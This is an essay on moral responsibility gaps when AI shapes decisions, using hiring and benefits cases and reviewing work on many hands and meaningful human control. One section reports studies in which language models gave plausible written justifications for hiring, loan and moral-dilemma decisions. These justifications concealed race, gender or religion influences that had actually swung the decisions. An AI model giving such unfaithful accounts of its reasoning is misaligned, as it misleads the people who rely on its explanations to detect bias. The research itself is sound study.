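The use of AI probably makes no difference to whether Herbert himself is to blame. Suppose a referee who dislikes Black women writes April a lukewarm letter, and Herbert turns her down because of it. She has lost the post because of her race and gender, but Herbert was in no position to know this. He has the same excuse that Baum and colleagues give him in the software case. Their argument works, but it also applies to decisions made without AI.

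The difference is whom April can turn to. The referee knew what he was doing and is to blame for it, and if Herbert had found the letter odd, he could have phoned him to ask for his reasons. Baum and colleagues say that software should give reasons because human experts do.

Laboratory tests are a harder comparison for this view, because they don't give reasons either. Suppose a blood test reads too high for patients from one ethnic group, nobody has noticed, and a doctor prescribes the wrong drug. The doctor is not to blame, and perhaps nobody else is. Most people would call this a misfortune and want the manufacturer to correct the test. If Herbert's case contains a responsibility gap, so does this one, even though it doesn't involve AI.

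A hiring recommendation still differs from a blood test. The test measures one stated quantity, usually with a known error rate, and the doctor decides what to do about the result. The recommendation already combines everything in the application, and there may be no agreed way to tell whether it was correct. It therefore does more of Herbert's job, and he has less to check it against.

Zeiser also distinguishes machine-learning systems from scientific studies and testimony by how people produce them. He accepts that we can't avoid relying on studies and testimony, including the value judgments behind them. But he argues that designers of machine-learning systems make value judgments at many stages, often by intuition and without a formal method that others could inspect. This is a difference of degree, and it would shrink if developers documented their choices as carefully as a good laboratory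 does.

What April lacks depends on how her rejection came about. If somebody was careless or prejudiced, she has somebody to blame, but if everyone took care, nobody deserves blame. Either way she has no explanation, and if nobody chose the weightings, the judgment that others were better than her didn't come from any person. The missing explanation seems the most serious lack, because without it she can't find out whether anyone is to blame.

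### Whether language models give their real reasons

A language model can write a fluent explanation for any recommendation it makes. Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes models' explanations of their own outputs as "highly plausible" but "questionably faithful". One reason it gives is that a model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how that process worked.

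Karvonen and Marks tested this in hiring. Where models had chosen applicants of one race or gender for interview more often, the researchers searched the written justifications for any mention of race or gender and found none. They then examined 63 résumés for which changing the applicant's apparent race or gender had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and none of the model's reasoning mentioned this. Models also favoured applicants in the alumni network of a historically Black college, and the reasoning didn't reveal this bias either. Baum and colleagues hoped an explanation would give Herbert a clue to this kind of bias.

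Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for unstated influences more systematically, using job, loan and university applications. A language model suggested features that might matter, and the researchers produced two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in one feature. They counted the feature as an unstated influence if it met two conditions:

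- it shifted decisions in one direction by a statistically significant margin;
- the model cited it as a reason in at most 30 percent of the cases in which the decision changed.

In the hiring task, five of the seven models had an unstated preference for women, and five had an unstated preference for applicants whose names or other details suggested they were Black. The effects were mostly between three and five percentage points. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, had already found only a limited correlation, below 0.6, between bias in models' written reasoning and bias in their answers. Reading a model's reasoning may give some warning of bias, but not a reliable one.

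In these hiring tests, race and gender worked in favour of the groups that April belongs to. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), which covers 29 models and 177 occupations, the models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones.

In one of the loan cases in Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two applications with identical finances that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one on the ground that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and approved the other on the ground that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. A loan officer who saw only one of these explanations would probably find it reasonable, and could adopt it as their own reason without knowing that the applicant's religion had affected which argument the model produced.

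This is a problem for one of the uses that Herrewijnen and colleagues propose for self-explanations, which is to assess them as arguments rather than treat them as reports of what caused the output. That would help Herbert choose the best candidate. If the software's argument is that people with April's qualifications soon leave for better jobs, he can check whether they do, whatever produced the argument. But he wouldn't discover discrimination this way, because a model could produce a respectable argument against April and an equally respectable one for a similar white applicant. A convincing explanation might even strengthen his excuse by making the bias harder to notice. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves warn that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

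Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They reason that a faithful explanation of one decision should help an observer to predict the model's decisions in similar cases. They had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted how the first model would answer about a slightly different patient or employee, both with and without its explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

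(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, for example, the score is 6/20, or 30 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that models have some access to what drives their answers, contrary to what Herrewijnen and colleagues assume.

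But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

These results are compatible with the hiring studies. An explanation can describe most of what drove a decision and still omit an influence of three or four percentage points. That omission matters little for predicting the model's decisions, but April's complaint is entirely about it.

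Better models may not solve this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were consistently better at editing an input to change their own prediction, which is one test of whether a model can identify what mattered. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear improvement with size among commercial models. Bias can also be reduced without explaining any decision. Karvonen and Marks edited how open models internally represent race and gender, which brought the differences in interview rates below 2.5 percentage points.

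Human explanations can be unfaithful too. A recruiter with an unconscious prejudice may sincerely say that April lacked experience. But software is much easier to test than a recruiter, because a tester can change the name on an application, run it again and compare the results. One test on April's application would prove little, since a language model can give different answers to the same input, and small biases become visible only over many cases. Arcuschin and colleagues used between 766 and 2,500 applications for each feature they tested. The company or the vendor could run a test on that scale, but Herbert couldn't do it with the applications on his desk.

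## The view that responsibility is spread among many people and organisations

The company and the vendor are better placed than Herbert to find a bias, so it seems odd to consider only his responsibility when April loses her chance at the post. Some philosophers think that everyone who shaped such a decision shares responsibility for it, and that the organisation may be responsible as well. But if each person has only a small share, perhaps nobody is responsible for what happened to April.

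### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. He rejected the usual solutions of blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or blaming the group as a whole. He preferred to ask what each official caused and whether they acted voluntarily.

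Officials have excuses ready for these questions, and Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) answers three of them:

- "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excuses one official, it also excuses each possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible.
- "I didn't know." An executive needn't have foreseen the particular mistake. It is enough that they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable.
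- "I had no choice." This usually means that the official didn't choose the range of options, but they still chose among them.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that she treated it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the habits of treating bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while refusing liability for them. She found many hands at several levels. No one person in a software firm makes all the development decisions, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware.

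Machine learning adds more hands, because developers often start from a model that another company has already trained. Suppose a benefits agency uses software to flag claims as probably fraudulent, and it rejects a valid claim. These people may all have contributed:

- a data supplier, whose records of past fraud cases include too many people from one district;
- the maker of a general-purpose model, who didn't know that anyone would use it on benefit claims;
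- the developers who adapted it and picked the version with the best average accuracy, which can hide a high error rate for a small group;
- the buyer who judged it suitable for the agency;
- the manager who set the score above which the software flags a claim;
- the officer who signed the rejection.

Cooper and colleagues think that tracing such harms back through a chain of reused models is technically difficult but possible. They are plausibly right that the causes can be traced, but finding where a bias entered doesn't show that anyone there was at fault.

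*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), a book by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, defines the problem more narrowly. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they define it as occurring when a collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome but no individual can. This excludes the cases that mostly worried Thompson, in which the responsible individuals exist but are hard to identify. The definition also assumes that a collective can be responsible.

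The agency is plainly a collective, but it is less clear whether the agency, the vendor and the data supplier together form one. The book also recognises looser collections of people who have no common aim but could reasonably be expected to organise to prevent a harm. An agency and a vendor that could easily have shared reports of wrong flags seem to qualify.

### Who could have prevented the rejection

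Some recent papers in logic define responsibility exactly enough to calculate who has it. On their definition, a person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, they had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, derive this definition from the principle, criticised by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. The definition therefore requires real access to alternatives, which Fischer thinks responsibility doesn't need.

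Suppose the agency's software flags a valid claim, and the claim is rejected unless officers override the flag. If there are two officers, they decide at the same time without conferring.

1. Both officers must agree to override, and neither does. Neither could have saved the claim alone, because the other might still have refused. Nobody is responsible, so there is a responsibility gap.
2. Either officer can override, and neither does. Each could have saved the claim, so both are responsible.
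3. There is only one officer, who doesn't override. That officer is responsible.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give a real case with the same structure as the first. In many US states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor support clemency. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible under this definition. Jiang and Naumov use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for cases where two or more people are responsible. They regard this as a defect too, because each person can blame the others.

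The agency can also make the opposite mistake and pay a false claim that the software had correctly flagged. The same reasoning gives these results if two officers make the same choice:

| Rule | Who is responsible if a valid claim is rejected | Who is responsible if a false claim is paid |
|---|---|---|
| Both must agree to override | Nobody | Both officers |
| Either can override | Both officers | Nobody |
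| One officer decides | That officer | That officer |

With two officers, a rule that removes the responsibility gap for one mistake creates a gap for the other. Naumov and Tao prove a more general result: when the answer is yes or no and everyone knows what has happened so far, a process has no gaps exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship". In such a process, whatever happens, there is a point at which one person can force either answer.

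The same person needn't always hold this power, and whoever holds it needn't use it. In one of their examples, a dean can decide a question or refer it to a committee. The dean is responsible even for what the committee decides, because the dean could have settled the matter alone. Likewise, a manager who could decide any flagged claim but sends them all to a panel would be responsible for the panel's decisions. An agency that worried only about wrongful rejections wouldn't need such a manager, since letting either officer override is enough to close that gap.

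### Responsibility for the gap itself

The order of decisions also matters. Suppose that both officers must agree, but the second sees what the first has chosen. If the first supports the override and the second refuses, the second is responsible, because their agreement would have saved the claim. If the first refuses, the claim is lost whatever the second does. The first couldn't have guaranteed a different result either, so there is still a responsibility gap.

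But the first officer could have prevented the gap by supporting the override, because somebody would then have been responsible if the rejection stood. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call this second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible for the outcome. If nobody has second-order responsibility either, someone may have third-order responsibility for that gap. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* people each act once, in a fixed order, and the outcome is bad, someone is responsible at some level no higher than *n*, so two levels are always enough for two officers who act in turn. If the officers decide simultaneously, neither can prevent the gap alone, so nobody has even second-order responsibility.

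Their informal example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible; otherwise, the chair is responsible for leaving no one to blame. A manager who lets flagged claims go through without assigning them to an officer is much like a chair who assigns no reviewer.

The main alternative is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome, which in the first officer case is the two officers together. Jiang and Naumov object that the members of such a group can blame each other, whereas second-order responsibility falls on an individual. But the reason it falls on that individual is odd, because the claimant's complaint is that she lost her benefit, and she would have the same complaint if somebody were to blame for the loss. The first officer seems to be at fault simply for refusing a valid claim, if there was no good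 reason to refuse it.

### Contribution, effort and knowledge

The article *Being implicated* describes a man trapped under a beam after an earthquake. Three passers-by, unaware of each other, hear him calling but walk on because the site is dirty and the weather is bad, and he dies. Lifting the beam would have taken two people, so none of them could have ensured his rescue alone, but it seems fair to be indignant at each of them. If two officers both refuse without good reason, it seems equally fair to blame both. The gap appears only because the definition requires a guarantee of success.

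Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, use a test without this requirement. Someone who can act intentionally and tell right from wrong is responsible for an outcome if they contributed causally to it and could have done something less likely to contribute. When both officers must agree to override a rejection, each refusal is enough to keep it in place, so each officer contributes. Each could also have supported the override, so both are responsible, leaving no gap in responsibility. This agrees with Thompson's answer to the official who says that someone else would have done it anyway.

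The strategy definition also ignores effort. If one officer votes to override and the other refuses at the same moment, the definition treats them alike because neither could have guaranteed the override. On Braham and van Hees's test, only the officer who refused is responsible. *A Logical Study of Moral Responsibility* considers another criterion that would separate them, on which people are not responsible for an outcome if they promoted the opposite outcome.

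A person may be able to prevent an outcome without knowing how. Naumov and Tao give the example of Alice holding a long and a short straw so that Bob can't tell which is which. Bob always has a winning choice, but it would be absurd to blame him for losing. They report that other researchers therefore hold a person responsible only if that person knew which strategy would prevent the outcome. They also show that this knowledge is surprisingly difficult to define when a decision has several steps.

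This requirement affects even the agency with a single officer. An officer who can't tell valid claims from false ones could avoid every wrongful rejection by overriding every flag, but the agency would then pay the false claims. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) addresses a similar problem, in which factories can save the fish in one lake by polluting another, by counting the death of fish in any lake as the harm. If either kind of wrong decision about a claim counts as the harm, the officer knows of no strategy that avoids it and so isn't responsible, which is the excuse Baum and colleagues give Herbert. Giving one person the final decision closes the gap only if that person can tell when the software is wrong.

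Finally, the definition gives only a yes or no answer. An officer with five minutes per case and an analyst who has seen the test results may both have been able to prevent a rejection, but it was much easier for the analyst. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes agents' capabilities into account when dividing responsibility among them.

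### Gaps, fragments and dictators

Braham and van Hees's test avoids the gap in the officer case, but has the drawback that it can fragment responsibility. Responsibility is fragmented when the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different features of it. In their example, a hiring committee can appoint Ben or Alice, who both work on the theory of collective choice, or Charlie, an economic statistician. The chair breaks a tie in favour of Ben. A member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department hiring another theorist, and a member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for its hiring a man, but neither is responsible for both.

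They prove that if a decision has at least three possible outcomes, a procedure that always avoids both gaps and fragmentation must have a dictator, meaning someone who can force any outcome. A procedure without a dictator may still avoid both in a particular decision, but it can't guarantee this. The proof assumes that everyone knows the relevant facts about the decision and that every alternative open to them is reasonable.

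Faced with this choice, Braham and van Hees accept fragmentation. A dictator concentrates power and loses what other people know, while gaps would let culpable managers off after disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak. Fragmentation also seems to describe the benefits case accurately. The data supplier may be responsible for the skewed records, the manager for a threshold that flagged too many people, and the officer for not opening the file. But anyone who wants to compensate the claimant must weigh these faults against each other, and each party can dispute the result.

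Their test doesn't remove every gap either. If two friends forget to agree where to meet and go to different places, neither could have made a better choice, so neither is responsible for missing the other. A gap can also arise if everyone has a justified but false belief that leads them to rule out what actually happens. Braham and van Hees once thought such cases too peculiar to worry about, but now say this isn't convincing outside committees. An example would be officers who had excellent grounds for being certain that a mistaken flag was correct.

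### Holding the organisation responsible

Two officers may each be unable to prevent a rejection alone, but the agency that employs them could have changed the rule. If the agency counts as a single agent, it had a way to prevent the rejection, so there is no longer a gap in responsibility. Mohsen and Naumov illustrate this with three factories that act in turn. Each must dump a load of waste into one of two lakes within its reach, and two loads in the same lake kill the fish. If the factories are separate agents, the fish can die without any one factory being responsible. If one company controls the last two factories, it can always prevent two loads from ending up in the same lake, so it is responsible whenever fish die.

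Putting the first two factories under one company doesn't help, because that company can't control where the third load goes. Similarly, a vendor that controls both the data and the model may be unable to prevent a wrongful rejection if the agency sets the threshold and handles the overrides.

Mohsen and Naumov also disagree that having several responsible parties is a defect. They recommend making at least two agents responsible for every harm, so that each can catch the other's error. This disagreement is partly about psychology, because two reviewers are no safeguard if each leaves the checking to the other.

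Another argument for organisational responsibility starts from cases in which the procedure produces a decision that nobody wanted. Suppose the agency rejects a claim only if the claimant had undeclared income, knew about it, and exceeded a limit. Three officers vote on each finding, and each doubts a different one. All three therefore oppose the rejection, but every finding passes by two votes to one, and software that combines the votes rejects the claim. Braham and van Hees report that Philip Pettit thinks no individual is responsible in such cases. Braham and van Hees reply that an officer could have voted against a finding that officer believed, to get the right result. But it is strange to demand this of someone whose job is to report findings honestly, so the fault seems to lie with the procedure.

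Thompson sets out two practical advantages of holding the organisation responsible, which are that it avoids unfairly blaming individuals and puts the burden on the party best able to pay compensation and make changes. He also accepts that an organisation can do more harm than its members are together to blame for. For example, a claims officer may be to blame for only a minute's carelessness, while the agency may have wronged thousands of people.

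The objection is that this lets individuals avoid blame. If only the organisation is responsible, either all its members are equally to blame or none are, whatever each of them did. Thompson's example is the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, which deliberately refused to judge the officials who had made the key decisions. One of its chairs later said that naming people would have torn the commission apart. Thompson thinks that an analysis that ignores individual responsibility gives later decision-makers poor guidance. He also points out that punishing an organisation still harms individuals, and not necessarily those at fault.

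He replies that the mistake is to hold *only* the organisation responsible. A court can fine an agency without excusing the manager who ignored complaints. This reply works well when some manager was at fault, but it helps less in the cases that van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart define, where no individual is responsible. In those cases, the agency would have to be responsible over and above its members. Porter and colleagues treat institutions as moral agents, but they think an institution's moral agency ultimately reduces to that of its individual members. If they are right, it is hard to see how an institution could deserve blame when none of its members does. Thompson doubts that much depends on whether an organisation is a moral agent, since people can fine or condemn it either way.

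For future harms, Thompson proposes making named people responsible for the design of the organisation. These overseers would watch for structural faults and correct them or recommend corrections. An overseer in a benefits agency might track how often officers override flags and how often appeals succeed. If the overseer ignored a bad pattern, there would be somebody to blame, even if many people had contributed to the harm. Thompson admits that this solves the problem of many hands by adding more people. Overseers also need inside knowledge, which people often get from colleagues they have befriended, and those friendships can compromise the independence that overseers need. Longo (2026) likewise argues in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* that organisations must assign accountability explicitly by role, because blame otherwise tends to fall on the nearest operator, who becomes a "moral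 crumple zone".

### Shared responsibility in a hospital

Hospitals already divide responsibility in this way. Bleher and Braun explain in *Diffused responsibility* that in Germany the head physician is legally responsible for a department, and the hospital's management for staff and equipment. A patient can also sue the attending physician personally for malpractice. Bleher and Braun ask what would happen if such a hospital adopted a "digital tumour board". In an ordinary tumour board, specialists from several fields meet to discuss how to treat a cancer patient. The digital version, like the breast cancer system that Zeiser discusses, works from physicians' past decisions. It scores the possible treatments and lists similar earlier cases.

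Bleher and Braun use "diffusion" more broadly than the logicians do, to cover any situation in which responsibility could reasonably go to several parties or in which it is unsettled who has it. In the hospital, those parties would include developers, software companies and the people whose records trained the system. Bleher and Braun argue that diffusion produces a gap only when it is managed badly, and that it can even lead to a fairer arrangement.

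They propose three ways to manage it:

- Designers should give people ways to monitor and control the system, and revise these as its use changes.
- Patients and clinicians should take part in developing it and in working out who is responsible for what.
- Hospitals should plan for errors, with clear standards of liability and a place where patients can complain and have their injuries acknowledged. Hospitals and other parties could also pool the financial risk.

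This is good advice for cases where responsibility is merely unsettled. For example, a clinician might follow a score she disagrees with because the system has always been right before. A hospital can decide in advance whether clinicians in that position should ask for a second opinion, and who must provide it. But Bleher and Braun also describe a case in which the software works as designed, the clinicians use it sensibly, and biased historical data lead to the wrong treatment for some patients. They ask who is to blame but don't answer. Perhaps somebody should have checked the data, in which case the hospital or the developer managed things badly. If everyone had made all the checks that could reasonably be expected, the patient could turn to a complaints office but would still have nobody to blame.

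## The view that systems can be designed so that someone is responsible

A complaints office helps only after a patient has come to harm. Some philosophers want to start earlier, by arranging software, people and rules so that at least one person is fit to be responsible for what the whole system does. They call this standard meaningful human control, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners demanded that people rather than computers stay in control of lethal force. Many governments and scholars accepted the principle, but engineers and officials had no detailed account of what it required.

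Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that a person can be in the loop without having much control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on takes part in the decision but has no basis for it. Someone else may act deliberately but not know what the machine can do. A law could still hold either of them responsible, but that would be unfair, and criminal courts would find it hard to enforce because they usually require knowledge and intention.

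### Tracking and tracing

A person has guidance control over an action when the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn each of these conditions into a requirement on the whole system of people and machines.

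Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition: the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human moral reasons. To say what "respond" means, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose an officer uses a system to find out whether there are children near a target. It tracks their presence if:

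1. it would report children if they were there;
2. it would not report children if they were not there.

The system must also track the officer's reasons for acting. If the people near the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the officer might have reason to act differently, and the system's behaviour would have to change accordingly.

A system can give the right answers without tracking the right thing. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies, but most of the wolf photographs it was trained on had snow in the background, and it had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Hiring software can fail in the same way. If it ranks most applicants sensibly but would have ranked April higher had she been white, it is tracking her race as well as her ability.

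Ownership becomes the tracing condition. Among the people who design or use the system, there must be at least one who is in a position to understand two things:

- what the system can do, and what effects its use may have;
- that other people may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this with settling an important matter by tossing a coin. The person who tosses it knows that the method is random, chooses it anyway, and can't blame the coin.

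Kozlovski notes that the framework deliberately leaves open how much the person must understand, so that it can fit different settings. If Herbert only has to know how the software usually behaves, he could qualify after some training. If he has to know how it arrives at each ranking, perhaps nobody qualifies, including the engineers.

Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, to gain an advantage. They count this as meaningful human control because the weapon responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad, and she is clearly culpable. By the same reasoning, a recruiter who set his software to reject Black women would have meaningful control over it. He would be to blame for the rejections, but April would still lose the post.

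### Why naming somebody is not enough

An organisation might try to meet the tracing condition by writing a name on a form. Roorda had made a similar but more careful argument, that autonomous weapons stay under sufficient control if commanders follow existing procedures for choosing targets, such as NATO's, because a commander who ignored the procedures would clearly be responsible for the result.

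Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept part of the argument. They agree that a person can control an event from far away or long beforehand, and that rules about who does what help to make people responsible. But a commander can have a duty to understand a weapon without being able to understand it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to assess before sending out such a weapon: its accuracy and explosive power, whether it could obey the law on that battlefield, how much supervision it needed, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could take it over, and how much training its operators had. A general may be unable to do all this even if the procedure requires it. Commanders who rely heavily on computers may also stop feeling that the results are theirs.

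They also describe a responsibility gap that can arise even when everyone means well. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders accept that this is their job, but poor training leads them to overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, so the tracing condition fails.

The same thing could easily happen in Herbert's company. The vendor's engineers may know they tested the software for bias against women and against Black applicants, but never for bias against Black women. They assume clients will run their own checks. Herbert accepts that hiring is his responsibility, but thinks accreditation covers every combination. This is fairly easy to fix, since the vendor only has to tell him what it didn't test.

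Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose plane has an automatic collision-avoidance system. He should check in advance that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked but didn't, and the system later prevents him from avoiding a crash, he is responsible because of that omission. But he has to rely on engineers and inspectors for most of what he knows, so designers have a duty to make such checks possible. This extends the tracing argument from one person's earlier choices to those of other people.

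Even then, April might lose the post because of a bias that nobody could have found, and nobody would be to blame. The tracing condition guarantees only that somebody was in a position to prevent foreseeable harm.

### The four gaps the design is meant to close

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that blame is only one of the things that can go missing. They distinguish four gaps:

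- In a culpability gap, somebody does wrong, or a harm occurs that people could have avoided, but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Their example is a road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their own decisions to each other. A doctor who relies on diagnostic software may be unable to tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis.
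- In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from a public agency. Software moves discretion from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors and whom the public can't easily question.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. An example is a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her product benefits the public and that its effects on privacy are not her concern.

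Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "moral accountability" for something close to what other philosophers call answerability. Their term "culpability" is closer to what those philosophers call accountability, in the sense that it is fair to blame the person.

The distinction is useful because a remedy for one gap may leave the others open. A new liability law might secure compensation without making any engineer more careful. Software that gives reasons might let Herbert explain April's rejection, but it wouldn't help a benefits claimant if the agency's contractor refused to disclose how its system worked. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of US states whose contractors couldn't or wouldn't explain failures in welfare systems. They call excessive faith in single remedies "solutionism" and propose meaningful human control as a way to address the four gaps together.

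The tracing condition applies most directly to active responsibility, since it requires people who are able and willing to prevent harm. It should also help with the other gaps, because someone who understands a system well enough to prevent harm can usually explain more about it and has fewer excuses for failing to act.

### A hiring tool, item by item

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, worked out what the conditions would require of a hiring tool. In their example, applicants record answers to set questions on video. Software scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice for traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. It learned to do this from current employees' interviews and annual performance evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists everyone above it. Applicants don't see their scores,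 and nobody gets an explanation. The employer likes the tool because it is cheap, and believes it is less prone to bias than people.

To meet the tracking condition, the employer would first have to say what the tool is for and what it must not do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call this its moral operational design domain, adapting car engineers' term for the conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to work. The employer may want less discrimination and more applicants, while applicants may care about how they present themselves, and these aims can conflict. Everyone also needs to mean the same thing by "competence". If past managers gave talkative employees better evaluations, the software may score talkativeness when the employer thinks it is scoring teamwork.

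For the tracing condition, they adopt the rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. If Herbert uses this tool, the rule affects his training, his time, his power to refuse, his access to reasons and what applicants can do if they object.

His training would have to cover what this particular tool's scores measure, which groups the vendor tested it on, and what mistakes it typically makes. He would learn little of this from a general course on AI. He also needs to know that rejected applicants may rightly hold him responsible, because the tracing condition requires both kinds of knowledge.

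Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues count having enough time as part of a person's ability to control a system. A driver whose car warns him only at the last second can't respond in time, and an employer who sees the assessments only after the selection is over can't control the selection. If Herbert has five hours for 200 applicants, he has 90 seconds for each. His company could give him more time or fewer applicants. If it does neither, much of the responsibility for careless rejections should shift to whoever set his workload.

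Herbert also needs authority to refuse a recommendation. The power to make the final decision is not enough if, like the manager Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe, he only signs off on the software's recommendations. If the company makes him write a justification whenever he departs from the software but not when he follows it, he has less freedom to refuse than his job description suggests.

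Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want explanations that connect what an applicant did in the interview to what the job requires. Their proposal resembles the reason-giving software that Baum, Mantel and colleagues proposed for Herbert. But Kozlovski reports that Santoni de Sio considers explainable algorithms neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps. This seems right for some roles. Good test results can be enough to make the executive who bought the tool responsible for the purchase, even if nobody can explain an individual score. But Herbert has to answer for individual rejections, so he needs more than good test results.

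Finally, applicants need a way to see and dispute their scores, and their complaints should reach someone who can change the outcome. Complaints also help with tracking, because they may be the first sign that the tool has gone wrong. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend logging every human decision that shapes the tool, so that an investigator could work back from a rejection to the person who set the pass mark or chose performance evaluations as training data. Those people should also know, when they make these choices, that they are responsible for the results.

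The list is demanding but has no clear threshold. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that a system completely lacking one of their properties is not under meaningful human control, but that a system with all of them still might not be. They say that how much of each property is enough depends on the context. A company could therefore do a little towards each one and claim to have met the standard.

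It is also hard to test whether a system meets this standard. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) say in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* that the methods remain underdeveloped. They put 24 people in a driving simulator with a partly automated car. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and the driver had to intervene. Drivers who had to fight the automation for the steering wheel tended to feel that the car didn't understand them. The drivers also rated how much control they had and how responsible they felt. Such ratings can show whether people feel responsible, but a company would also have to test whether they understand the system.

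### Which reasons count

Software always responds to somebody's reasons, and in hiring some of those reasons may be bad. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) set out to remove an ambiguity in the standard. According to Kozlovski, Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons, which are good reasons for acting, rather than people's motivating reasons. On this version, a tool that served managers' wish to hire people like themselves would fail the tracking condition.

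Veluwenkamp's version fits what April wants from hiring software, but it separates meaningful human control from responsibility. A commander who knowingly launches an unlawful attack is responsible if anyone is, yet her weapon isn't tracking good reasons. So a system can fail Veluwenkamp's stricter test even when it is obvious whom to blame.

Kozlovski objects that people are sometimes entitled to act on bad reasons. It seems right for a self-driving car to refuse an order to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. But suppose a gambling addict tells the car to drive him to a casino, where he means to gamble away his child's college fund. His decision is terrible, but it isn't obvious that the car should refuse.

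One reply is to limit what the system judges. Designers could prevent the car from assessing the passenger's reasons for a journey and from leaving the road except in an emergency. Hiring software could exclude race even if a manager wants it considered, but let the company decide whether to prefer experience to good grades. This division is sensible, but somebody has to decide what the system may judge, and the tracing condition should apply to that person too.

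### Choices that reasons do not settle

Kozlovski argues that even when everyone agrees which reasons count, those reasons often fail to show which option is best. He uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they aren't exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and it usually wouldn't.

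This is a problem for tracking, because software that ranks the options has to put one of them first even when the reasons don't show which is best. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose ordering reasons by how closely they are tied to the immediate action. In their example, Lucy takes the wheel of her automated car but fails to slow down for an obstruction. The car takes back control, because her wish to steer is not allowed to override the more general aim of safety. This ordering works when one kind of reason clearly has priority. But in Kozlovski's example, an officer deciding how to respond to a mutiny must weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Software could give each of these a number and calculate an answer, but the numbers would be invented.

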